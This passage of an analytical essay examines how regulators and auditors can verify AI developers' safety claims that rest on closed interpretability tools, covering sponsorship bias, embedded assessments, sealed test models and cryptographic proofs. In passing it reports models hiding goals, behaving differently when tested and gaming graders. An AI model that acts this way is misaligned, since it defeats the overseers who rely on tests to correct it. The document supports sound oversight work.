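Courts also have the protection of an opposing side that pays someone to look for weaknesses in the evidence, while a regulator may hear only from the developer. Seth and Sankarapu distinguish satisfying a law, which a developer can often do with its own documents, from giving outsiders something they can verify. They call a safety claim "fragile", even if it may be true, when no independent party can reproduce the check behind it or when the evidence doesn't support the conclusion drawn from it.

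A regulator still needs error rates under a lower standard of proof. The alarm in the example was useful because the tool flagged flawed models five times as often as sound ones. If it flagged sound models just as often, at 15%, an alarm would leave her estimate at 1%. With a closed tool, she may be unable to tell which is the case. Even without an admissibility hearing, somebody has to run the tool on sound models and count the false alarms.

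## Does it matter who builds, chooses and pays for the tool?

The person who counts a tool's false alarms usually works for the developer or for a company the developer picked. Even an honest evaluator may have a stake in the result. Courts faced the same problem with TrueAllele, a DNA-analysis program whose inventor had co-written most of its peer-reviewed validation studies.

### Where an interest can enter without fraud

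Suppose a developer wants to release a model on Friday, and its interpretability team has a week to look for hidden goals. Nobody plans to mislead anyone, but the team and its managers still have to decide:

- **Which tool to build.** Money tends to go first to tools that help engineers improve the product. A tool for detecting answers that flatter paying customers may not exist.
- **Which model and prompts to examine.** The team may have studied a version from two weeks earlier, with prompts written for the previous model.
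- **Which layer and threshold to use.** Several respectable settings may give different answers, as they did for GPT-2.
- **Which results to publish.** A clean result takes one sentence in a system card, while an alarm that nobody could explain may seem too confusing to include.
- **When to stop.** After an alarm the team looks for bugs. After a clean result it moves on to the next task.

The last habit makes a clean result weaker evidence that a model is sound, though it is easy to defend because many alarms come from bugs. Suppose the tool catches 40% of hidden goals and wrongly flags 1% of sound models. The team repeats the test after every alarm and drops the alarm if the second run is clean. If the runs are independent, the team now reports only 16% of hidden goals (0.4 × 0.4) and flags only 0.01% of sound models. A reported alarm is then much stronger evidence of a hidden goal. But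 if a model had a 10% chance of a hidden goal before testing, a clean report lowers that only to about 8.5%. A reader who knew only the tool's published error rates would estimate about 6%.

Who chooses the tool may matter more than who builds or pays for it. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, model a regulator who can learn only a limited amount about a firm's algorithm. Audits can help her, but how much depends on the design of the audit tool. She does best to inspect the parts of the algorithm that the firm's incentives are most likely to have distorted, and a firm that picks the tool has little reason to choose one that inspects those parts. Blattner and colleagues also find that requiring algorithms simple enough to be fully transparent is wasteful if the best algorithms are complex and the firm's interests aren't too far from the regulator's.

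### When the explainer and the reader want different things

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) go further and argue that after-the-fact explanations can't fulfil their legal purpose when the explainer and the reader have opposing interests.

One of their examples is a bank that refuses a loan. The applicant wants to know why, so that he can contest the decision or do better next time, and the bank's software gives a reason, such as his low income. The reason helps him only if it is true, but a complicated model usually has no single true reason for a decision. Bordt and colleagues applied four standard explanation methods to the same prediction and got markedly different accounts of which facts had mattered. On a German credit dataset, they found more than 100 different explanations per person of the form "you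 would have got the loan if...".

The bank chooses the explanation method, its settings, the comparison data and the model, so it can give whichever plausible explanation is hardest to contest without saying anything false. An outside examiner can check whether the explanation matches the model's decisions only if she can query the model. Bordt and colleagues argue that, if she can, she should ignore the explanation and design her own tests of the model's decisions.

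People can also manipulate explanations deliberately. Huang and Hooker, who study insurance pricing models, advise executives to treat explanations as "signals, not proof".

The argument applies only partly to readings of a language model, because Bordt and colleagues studied explanations of single decisions based on tables of personal data. Some safety claims are easier to check, since auditing games can measure a tool's detection rate even if no explanation of the model is uniquely correct. But testing decisions directly is harder with a language model, because it may behave differently when tested. A loan model gives an examiner the same answer it would give a customer, whereas Fable 5.2 cheated far less often when its prompt mentioned a benchmark.

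Bordt and colleagues accept that explanations are useful when everyone shares a goal, as when engineers debug their own model. They also think long-term dealings give people a reason to be honest, since someone who has to keep giving explanations loses trust when one turns out to be wrong. Developers have that reason because they publish a system card with each major model. But it encourages honesty only if somebody can test the explanations, and a wrong explanation from a closed tool may never be discovered.

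### Sponsored trials and paid auditors

Researchers have studied the effect of sponsorship thoroughly in medicine. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* describes a review of 48 papers by Cochrane, an organisation known for its systematic reviews of medical evidence. The review found that industry-sponsored studies of drugs and devices were more likely than others to report that a product worked, less likely to find harms, and more likely to conclude that the treatment was beneficial. A later Cochrane review, published in 2017, combined 75 studies that compared more than 8,000 trials. Its results were much like those of earlier reviews, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

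*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports on 409 industry-funded trials. The results favoured the sponsor's product in 92% of the trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. Some of this gap may not be due to bias, because a company might pay the whole cost only for its most promising drugs. Making the full protocol available didn't clearly help. Trials with an available protocol favoured the sponsor 90% of the time, compared with 84% for the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

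*Negative pressure wound therapy*, a review of a wound treatment, cites a comparison in which industry-supported meta-analyses reached more favourable conclusions than Cochrane reviews of the same drugs. Better drugs can't explain that difference. The review also lists practices that researchers have associated with sponsorship, including unsuitable comparisons, selective reporting and limits on publication. A supplier of interpretability tools could make an unsuitable comparison by testing its product against an older tool instead of against questioning the model, which did better than most internal tools in AuditBench.

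The most relevant evidence on auditors comes from an experiment in Gujarat, India, published by Esther Duflo and colleagues in 2013. Industrial plants there normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution, and those auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had some of their readings checked. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants cut their pollution.

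The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from changing who paid. The checks may have mattered just as much, and they required measuring the same chimney a second time. Outsiders can't repeat a measurement like this when it was made with a closed tool on a closed model.

Bond issuers also usually pay the agencies that rate their bonds. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later failed. Poor models of the housing market also contributed to those ratings, so the Gujarat experiment is better evidence about the effect of payment.

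### Could stricter audits make developers less open?

Regulators might respond to all this by demanding that developers open their tools. Lambin and Raizonville (2022), in *Algorithmic Explainability and Obfuscation under Regulatory Audits*, use a simple model to show how that could go wrong. In their model, a firm runs an algorithm that may misbehave, and it chooses two things: how explainable to make the algorithm, *x*, and how likely the algorithm is to comply with the rules, *p*. The regulator audits the firm with probability *m*. If the algorithm has misbehaved, an audit detects this with probability *η*(*x*), and the firm pays a fine *F*. The firm tries to minimise its total cost:

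*C*(*x*) + *Ψ*(*x*, *p*) + (1 − *p*) × *m* × *η*(*x*) × *F*

*C* is the cost of making the algorithm more or less explainable than it would naturally be. *Ψ* is the cost of compliance, which falls as explainability rises because the firm can find its own faults more easily. The last term is the expected fine.

Suppose the algorithm has a 20% chance of misbehaving, the regulator audits half the time, and the fine is $100 million. The expected fine is then $10 million times the audit's detection rate. If a more explainable algorithm would save the firm $3 million in compliance costs but raise the detection rate from 20% to 60%, the expected fine would go up by $4 million, and the firm would rather stay opaque. If the detection rate rose only to 30%, the fine would go up by $1 million and explainability would be worth up to $2 million to the firm. (In the full model, the firm and the regulator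 would also adjust *p* and *m*.)

When explainability doesn't help the auditor, the threat of audits always leads firms to invest in it. The main result, which follows the same logic, is that this threat may instead lead firms to make their algorithms more opaque than they would have been with no audits, if explainability helps the auditor a lot and the firm only a little. The published version, *From Black Box to Glass Box* (Lambin and Raizonville, 2025), keeps this conclusion. Making firms disclose how explainable their algorithms are can also backfire if the regulator then mainly audits the explainable ones because those audits succeed more often.

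Audits encourage firms to invest when a developer can find its own faults without making an outsider's audit any easier. Closed tools allow this, which is a serious argument for tolerating them. If regulators could demand every interpretability tool that a developer built, some developers might build fewer.

However, the argument supports letting developers keep such tools, not counting the results as evidence. In the model, explainability benefits a firm by reducing its faults, not by letting it tell the regulator that it found none. Lambin and Raizonville also assume that the regulator has to prove misconduct. They note that firms would have much stronger reasons to invest in explainability if they had to prove their innocence, which is roughly what a safety case requires. The model is purely theoretical, and its audits never find misconduct that didn't happen. Real interpretability tools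 raise false alarms, so a developer might also keep a tool closed for fear of being wrongly accused.

### Who owns the toolmakers?

Buying interpretability results from a separate company avoids one conflict of interest, because that company has no model to defend. But companies that make interpretability tools need investors and customers, and AI developers can be both.

Goodfire is the clearest example. Its *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* names Anthropic as an investor. PYMNTS's *Anthropic-Backed Goodfire Raises $50 Million to Access AI’s ‘Internal Thoughts’* describes this as Anthropic's first investment in another startup. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the investment reflected a belief that this kind of research is among the best bets for making neural networks understandable. Goodfire later raised another $150 million, mostly from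 venture capital funds, at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* lists Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and the biology research organisation Arc Institute as partners.

The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four organisations that would assess OpenAI's models and safeguards from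 inside the company.

So Goodfire is assessing a company that considered buying it for at least four times Goodfire's last announced valuation, and one of Goodfire's investors is that company's main rival. Goodfire might have a reason to soften its report, to avoid putting off a buyer, and a reason to make it harsher, to suit the investor. There is no sign that either incentive has affected its work. They might partly cancel out, but readers can't tell which is stronger. OpenAI's protocols for the assessors at least cover conflict disclosures and cool-off periods.

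A vendor also has its own interests, which don't always favour a clean result. A dramatic discovery shows that its tool works, so a vendor looking for customers may be too quick to announce one. Once it has helped a customer fix a model, it has a reason to find that the fix succeeded. Goodfire sells a platform that can both monitor models and change how they behave. It says it halved one language model's hallucinations with training based on interpretability. A buyer would reasonably want somebody else to measure that improvement.

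### Auditors who need permission

Refusing the developer's money solves only part of the problem. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is another of OpenAI's four assessors. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms in unusual detail. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides devices and workspace. For six weeks, Transluce's staff can study a handful of models, including their raw chains of thought, and a selection of OpenAI's internal alignment tests.

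OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for non-public information to be redacted. Transluce controls the rest of its report but can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public couldn't tell from the report whether it had found a serious fault in one of them.

The agreement has some good protections. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and the full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. But Transluce hopes for broader access in early 2027, which OpenAI may be less keen to grant after a damaging report. Even if no auditor softens a finding, a developer that picks its own auditors could gradually end up with the ones who find less.

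Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, has six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls its right to explain the limits of its work publicly an essential part of the deal. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that, according to Apollo, OpenAI narrowed the pilot, so Apollo may be unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it. If Apollo had not been free to say so, the public might have mistaken an inconclusive result for a reassuring one.

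Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive, and Transluce agrees that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also thinks the pilot falls short of the promise, but points out that the assessors are credible and that OpenAI let them in voluntarily. Partial outside access is clearly better than none, provided readers know what the assessors didn't see.

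### What developers can say in reply

Developers know their own models best, and sometimes this knowledge determines whether a tool works. In Anthropic's auditing game, the NLA's success depended on the choice of layer, and earlier research on the same model had pointed to the right one. An outsider with no stake in the result might have picked the wrong layer.

Developers also have their own reasons to look for faults in their models. A model that answers English questions in Russian annoys customers, and Anthropic didn't need an order to find out why Opus 4.6 was doing it. Companies that use their own models to write code are likely to be among the first harmed by a model that sabotages code.

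They have also published some embarrassing results. Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI showed that models could increasingly favour what a grader would reward over users' instructions or the stated preferences of OpenAI's leadership as reinforcement learning progressed. NLA researchers also helped expose the limits of NLAs.

These replies are convincing for faults that hurt the developer as much as anyone else, but less so when a fault is profitable or fixing it would delay a release. For example, an AI model that flatters its users may keep more of them. In Lambin and Raizonville's model, firms are more likely to choose opacity when misconduct brings them a large private benefit. Before relying on a developer's reading, a regulator could ask what the developer would have lost if the reading had shown the opposite.

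### Do findings against interest deserve more weight?

People often trust a supplier more when it reports a flaw in its own model than when it reports that the model is clean, and the arithmetic mostly supports them. Suppose a tool catches 90% of flaws and wrongly flags 3% of sound models, and a reader starts with a 10% chance that the model has a flaw. When the tool raises an alarm, the supplier may publish it, or persuade itself that the alarm is false and report the model as clean.

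| What the supplier does with alarms | Chance of a flaw after a clean report | Chance of a flaw after a published alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes all of them | 1.1% | 77% |
| Drops half, true and false alike | 5.8% | 77% |
| Drops half of the true ones and 80% of the false ones | 5.8% | 89% |
| Drops all of them | 10% | No alarms published |

If the supplier drops half of its alarms at random, the rest are as strong evidence as before, because published alarms fall by half for flawed and sound models alike. Clean reports become weaker evidence, since many of them now come from models that set off the alarm. A published alarm becomes stronger evidence only if the supplier is better at dropping false alarms than true ones, which is likely because a supplier that dislikes alarms will probably investigate them hard. With a closed tool, the reader doesn't know which row of the table applies,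 and that uncertainty weakens a clean report much more than an alarm.

Some admissions harm a company less than they appear to. Anthropic's report that Opus 4.6 recognised tests also advertised what NLAs can do. Admitting to a fault that engineers have already fixed may improve a company's reputation. And a vendor that reports a fault in a model made by its investor's rival isn't acting against its own interest.

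A company's admission is also better evidence that it believes a finding than that the finding is correct. Anthropic had no obvious reason to exaggerate how often Mythos 5.2 connects its awareness of a test to its choices, so readers can be fairly confident that the company believes its 43% figure. But the figure could still be too high or too low, because the tools behind it could be wrong.

Developers could make their clean results more credible by committing in advance to run a specific test, with specified settings and on a specified version of the model, and to publish the result whatever it is. Outsiders would still need a way to check that the developer ran that test and reported the actual result.

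## What can outsiders verify without publication of the tool?

A supplier can let outsiders check a lot without publishing anything. Hunter Anderson's lawyers could have tested TrueAllele on about 27,000 DNA profiles without reading its code. Suppose a developer states that it read a model's activations and found no hidden goal. The statement could mislead because the tool misses most hidden goals, because an analyst tried different settings until one showed no hidden goal, or because the team examined an earlier version of the model. These faults call for different checks, and few of those checks require outsiders to have their own copy of the tool.

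### Reasons for keeping a tool closed

Developers most often cite trade secrets as their reason for withholding a tool, since a rival could copy a good interpretability method. Companies make the same argument about other information. In *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) quote Meta's explanation that its "data mixes are intentionally withheld for competitive reasons". Competition is a fair reason not to publish but, as with TrueAllele's code, a weak reason to refuse access to a vetted auditor who doesn't compete with the developer.

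Theft is a more serious worry, because someone who stole Claude's natural language autoencoder (NLA), for instance, would have most of Claude. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) lists theft, tampering and leaks among the risks of letting evaluators work remotely, and foreign states among the possible attackers. Every extra copy is another target, even if the person holding it is honest. But an auditor who works on the developer's own machines doesn't need a copy.

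Privacy matters because the readings often come from users' conversations. OpenAI cited privacy when the New York Times sought records of ChatGPT's outputs in a copyright case, although Cen and colleagues point out that the company had itself used such conversations as training data. An auditor can work with transcripts with the names removed, or write her own. A developer can also disclose a probe's threshold without compromising users' privacy.

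The last worry is that a tool will stop working once it is public. A developer could train its model until the tool no longer detected a flaw, without removing the flaw, and descriptions of the tool could end up in the training data of later models. Companies do sometimes work to pass a test without fixing the problem it is meant to detect. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, then ran the same searches and deleted what it found. However, keeping a tool private doesn't stop the developer that built it from training against it, as Anthropic can with its own NLA. The argument for secrecy is much stronger when the tool belongs to an outside institute, which should above all keep it from developers.

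The risk of theft is the only one of these reasons that justifies much restriction on a vetted auditor, and it justifies limiting what she can take away more than what she can see.

### How deep the access goes

The usual scheme for describing an auditor's access comes from Casper and colleagues, who borrowed part of it from software testing. The right-hand column applies the scheme to the claim about the hidden goal.

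| Access | What the auditor gets | What she could do about the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to her own prompts | Question the model |
| Grey-box | Some internals, such as one layer's activations | Run a tool of her own on that layer |
| De facto white-box | Permission to run any analysis without copying the weights | Plant flaws in copies of the model, or train her own NLA, on the developer's machines |
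| White-box | Everything, including the weights | The same, on her own machines |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, code, data and internal test results | Look for unreported runs and odd settings |

Casper and colleagues don't list interpretability among the uses of grey-box access, but Tlaie and Farrell think an evaluator could do a good deal with access to a single layer, including running sparse autoencoders. Tlaie and Farrell seem right in the case of NLAs, since an NLA reads only one layer.

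Later work adds people and resources to the list. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to interview staff and read governance records. An interview may be the easiest way to learn that a team tried four other tools first. Cen and colleagues add expertise, computing power and infrastructure. NLAs need so much computation that an auditor who has the activations but no computing budget can do little with them.

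In 2024, Casper and colleagues wrote that the known outside audits of leading proprietary models had relied on black-box access and limited documents such as model cards. Access has since improved. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their most capable internal models, with access to the raw chains of thought. OpenAI is giving Transluce similar access. Chains of thought are text, though, so they don't provide the activations that interpretability tools need.

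Goodfire's assessment at OpenAI could go further, because Goodfire specialises in reading activations. If OpenAI supplies the activations, Goodfire will be an outside company using its own tools to examine a closed model. Some of those tools are also proprietary, so the public would have a second closed tool to ask about.

### Sealed test models

An auditing game can measure a closed tool's accuracy if someone other than the supplier sets up the game. An outside body might make 40 copies of the target model and train a hidden flaw into 20 of them. It gives the other 20 a similar amount of harmless training, so that signs of retraining alone don't reveal which copies are flawed. The supplier declares the tool's settings, runs it on all 40 copies and submits a verdict on each. The outside body can then compare the verdicts with its key without seeing the tool.

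Suppose the tool catches 18 of the 20 flawed models and raises no false alarms. At 95% confidence, its true detection rate could still be as low as 72% and its false-alarm rate as high as 14%. At those worst-case rates, a clean result would lower a 10% chance of a flaw to about 3.5%, rather than the 1.1% that the observed rates would give. Showing that the false-alarm rate is below 3% would take 99 sound models with no false alarms. That would require a lot of retraining, but AuditBench includes 56 flawed models, so tests on this scale seem possible.

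Keeping the test secret is harder. The developer won't want copies of its model to leave its machines, but if the outside body plants the flaws in the model there, the developer could look them up in the training records. The two sides would need a facility that neither controls alone. The problem is smaller when the tool's supplier is a separate company, because the supplier doesn't run the developer's machines.

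A supplier might also score well by questioning the models instead of using the tool, so a second team should attempt the same test using only questions. A supplier that knows it is being scored may also spend far more time on each sealed model than on the real one.

Mixing test cases into routine work would help with that last problem. Godinot and colleagues study a related one, in which a regulator checks whether an algorithm treats two groups equally and the provider falsifies some of its answers. With 400 questions split evenly between the groups, the provider can hide a gap of one percentage point by changing two answers. To catch this, the regulator includes *k* questions whose true answers it already knows. If the provider changes *m* of *n* answers and can't recognise the known ones, then:

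chance of catching it = 1 − (1 − *m*/*n*)^*k*

If the regulator knows 20 of the 400 answers and the provider changes two, the regulator has about a 10% chance of catching it. Godinot and colleagues therefore make the provider answer a much larger set of questions and use cryptography to hide which ones will count, so the provider has to falsify many more answers to be confident of passing. If it had to change one in ten, the regulator would catch it about 88% of the time.

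The protocol deals with yes-or-no decisions, so it wouldn't apply directly to paragraphs of NLA text. But an auditor could use the same idea on a supplier that scores thousands of transcripts, by slipping in some whose correct scores she already knows. The test would still measure only how well the tool finds planted flaws.

### Other models and other tools

Outsiders can repeat a published method on an open model, as they can with Anthropic's NLAs. This tells them whether the method can work, but not whether the supplier's closed version does. The supplier could provide some evidence about its version by running it on the same open model. If its results differed a lot from the outsiders', the published description would probably be missing something.

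Applying an independent tool to the same target tests the claim more directly. This requires access to the target's activations but not to the supplier's tool. Suppose two tools each catch 40% of hidden goals and wrongly flag 1% of models without them. A clean result from one tool lowers a 10% chance of a hidden goal to about 6%. Clean results from both lower it to about 3.9% if the tools' misses are independent. But two tools that read the same layer may well miss the same goals, in which case the second result adds almost nothing. When the tools disagree, someone has to find out which one is wrong, as with STRmix and TrueAllele.

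### Working inside the developer's walls

An auditor who can read the tool's records can check things that no accuracy test would settle, such as how many settings the team tried, which tokens it sampled, and whether all the deceitful examples used to build a probe came from crime novels. Casper and colleagues describe three ways to protect the developer: software that lets auditors run analyses without downloading the weights, secure rooms, and contracts or court orders that forbid disclosure.

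In 2025, Tlaie and Farrell called on-site evaluation the preferred format but considered it unfeasible. METR's staff have since spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, so on-site evaluation is feasible, at least for a small team.

Auditors who work on the other side's machines risk losing their work. In the New York Times case, OpenAI gave the newspapers' lawyers two virtual machines on which to search its training data. Cen and colleagues report that the programs and search results on one machine were lost partway through the search, after the Times had put in more than 150 hours. The Times blamed OpenAI's engineers, and OpenAI blamed the way the machine had been used. Auditors of a closed tool should be able to keep their own record of what they ran, even if they can't keep a copy of the tool.

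An inspector also sees only the records that exist. If an analyst tried six thresholds and saved only one, the inspector may later find nothing wrong.

### Fixing the plan in advance

A developer can prevent that by committing to a plan before it starts the analysis. It writes down the tool version, the layer, the threshold and what would count as an alarm, then publishes a cryptographic hash of the document. A hash is a short string that changes completely if anyone alters a single character of the document. The public learns nothing about the method, but an auditor who later reads the plan can confirm that nobody has edited it since the hash was published.

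The hash doesn't prove that the developer wrote the plan before running the analysis. An outsider can make it much harder to fit the plan to a known result by making some of the choices after the developer has committed to the rest. For instance, if an auditor had picked the tokens for Anthropic's measurement of test awareness after the company had committed to everything else, Anthropic couldn't have known the result in advance. Committing before the model has finished training would be safer still.

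A fixed plan protects readers from results that depend on a lucky choice among several settings. The plan can still be bad, though, because fixing it doesn't improve a tool that catches 15% of flaws.

### Proving which model was examined

Neither a sealed test nor a fixed plan shows that the developer examined the model it later released. Cryptography may soon help establish this. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) describes FlashProve, a prototype that lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that a particular response came from it. It uses a zkSNARK, a short proof that someone carried out a computation correctly, which others can check without seeing the secret inputs, in this case the model's weights.

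Such proofs were impractical until recently. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) estimates that the best earlier methods took thousands of times as much computation as ordinary use. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives an overhead of 70 to 95 times for FlashProve. That is still too much to prove every response, but an auditor could ask for proofs of a random sample after the developer had recorded all its results. Proving one response in 100 would add roughly 70% to 95% to the total computation. If the developer had used a different model for 5% of the responses, proofs of 100 randomly chosen responses would expose the substitution more than 99% of the time.

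*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes an approach that takes less computation, using compact hashes of a model's activations that can reveal when someone has changed the model. The person checking has to rerun the model, so the method suits an auditor with secure access better than a member of the public.

*AViD Workshop 2026*, the organisers' account of the event, describes proof of a model's version as both practical with current methods and commercially useful, since an auditor could confirm that the running model is the one evaluators tested. This would close a gap like the one between the validated versions of TrueAllele and the version used in Pickett's case.

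FlashProve covers a model's responses, but a safety claim based on an NLA also depends on the activations and the NLA's own text. An NLA's verbalizer is also a language model, so a developer could in principle extend the proof to it. Readers would then know which tool produced a sentence and which model it was about, but not whether the sentence was true.

### Four levels of assurance

An audit report should tell readers how much the auditors took on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for this purpose. At AAL-1, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they use more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look more broadly at risks across the company. At AAL-4, the highest level, verification is continuous and auditors can rule out significant deception by the company.

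In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues rated the best current practice as AAL-1. They recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and want the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, for technical and organisational reasons. Some of the paper's many authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain work from its recommendations. These authors also have more experience than most people in asking companies for access.

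The levels show how far to trust an auditor's endorsement of a reading from an unpublished tool. At AAL-1, the auditor might accept the developer's account of the tool and check that the conclusion follows. At AAL-4, the auditor would have to rule out that the developer had used a different tool, tested a different model or left out an alarm. Sealed tests, fixed plans and cryptographic proofs would help, but nobody has yet combined them into a routine audit.

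### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 had some features of AAL-2. It examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, not interpretability. Outsiders can't judge that speedup without confidential data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how the assessment worked. METR put in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

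In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The public can read this estimate but can't check most of the support for it, because METR discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could accelerate other developers.

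Readers know that material is missing from the report only because METR had negotiated the right to say so, and to say whether its findings depended on that material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Without those terms, the report might have looked like a complete account based on rather thin evidence.

Confidential access gave METR something to correct in Anthropic's August risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the report's public and private versions. The public version said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speedup factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks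 from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR has criticised Anthropic before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the corresponding section of Anthropic's February report and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the staff survey was weak. Reviews are also not always heavily redacted. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to the Frontier Risk Report's conclusions beyond what the report noted.

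Still, readers of the November assessment have to trust METR instead of Anthropic, and they can't check either. This is an improvement, because METR doesn't sell Claude. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its staff and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain how to put it together. A second opinion is most useful when evidence is ambiguous, and the redactions prevent outsiders from giving one. The public would be in much the same position if an auditor read thousands of NLA explanations in confidence.

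In November, a UK House of Commons committee seeking a second opinion asked Anthropic for METR's full report. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in a letter titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. He cited commercial sensitivity but accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee, replied the same day in a letter with the same title. He argued that commercial secrecy may justify not publishing material but doesn't rule out showing it to a committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

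Byrne has the stronger argument, provided the committee can keep the report secure. Anthropic said it was concerned that the information would help rival developers, and a parliamentary committee does not compete with it. But much of this access remains voluntary. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that in September the company declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute.

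### Replacing one kind of access with another

Cen and colleagues argue that one kind of access can often substitute for another, so disputes like this needn't be fought over a single document or set of weights, as they often are. A party that can't have the model's weights might manage with the right to query the model, enough computing power and the logs of what users saw. A company that won't release its source code might offer design documents, internal test results and supervised testing.

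Whether something else can substitute for publishing a tool depends on what outsiders need to verify. In a California murder case, People v. Superior Court (Chubbs), the judges refused access to TrueAllele's code partly because the defence expert already understood the published method. A description of a method is a poor substitute for code, since many different programs can fit it. Nothing in FST's published method, for example, indicated that the program had a function that discarded data. A working copy that outsiders can test on samples of known origin is a much better substitute, and for an NLA it may even be better than the weights. Only records or interviews can show whether the analyst hid unfavourable runs.

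Cen and colleagues count 24 TrueAllele proceedings in which the parties disputed access to the source code, and courts refused to order disclosure in 21. They write that a party seeking access has to show why it needs the material, but often can't do so without seeing it. They call this the privatization of proof and propose a three-part test for judges.

In the imagined lawsuit over the model that broke into a company's systems, the company asks for the weights of the developer's NLA to check the claim that the model thought its target was simulated. The judge first asks whether the company needs more access to prove its case, and whether it could prove it with everything the developer has. If either answer is no, the request fails.

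She then compares the benefit and risk of the request with those of a baseline, which is the least access needed to reproduce the facts behind the claim:

benefit of request / risk of request ≥ benefit of baseline / risk of baseline

The baseline here might be the right to rerun the attack on the same model. Suppose that right is worth $2 million to the company and exposes the developer to $1 million of risk, a ratio of 2. The NLA's weights might be worth $50 million but carry $100 million of risk. That ratio is 0.5, which is below the baseline, so the request fails. A supervised session in which the company's expert runs the NLA on transcripts she chooses might be worth $3 million and carry $1 million of risk, a ratio of 3, so that request passes.

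In the last step, the developer can offer an alternative, such as a secure room, if it is equally useful for proving the point and its ratio is no worse.

The test is sensible in outline, but the numbers would be very hard to agree on. Cen and colleagues measure benefit by what the requesting party would have to spend to get equivalent access for itself. For a frontier model that could be enormous, and any estimate of the risk of a leak would be mostly guesswork. The first step could also give the wrong result with an immature tool. If even the developer couldn't establish from its NLA what the model believed, the company requesting access would be refused on the ground that access wouldn't help. The judge should then also refuse to let the developer rely on the reading.

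According to Cen and colleagues, a developer that considers its secrets too valuable to show anyone can still withhold them if it accepts an adverse inference. The judge or jury may then assume that the missing evidence would have hurt the developer's case.

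## What do AI laws and audit rules require?

No AI law in the European Union, California or New York specifies how accurate an interpretability tool must be before a developer can cite its results. These laws mostly require developers to assess risks and describe how they did it. They differ in who sees the description and in whether an authority can examine the model for itself.

| Rules | May a developer rely on its own closed tool? | Who sees the method? | Can an authority repeat the test? |
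|---|---|---|---|
| EU, most capable general-purpose models | Yes | The European Commission, on request | It can test the model, but its right to run the developer's tool is unclear |
| EU, high-risk systems, mostly from December 2027 | Yes | Authorities, and sometimes an outside certifier | Sometimes |
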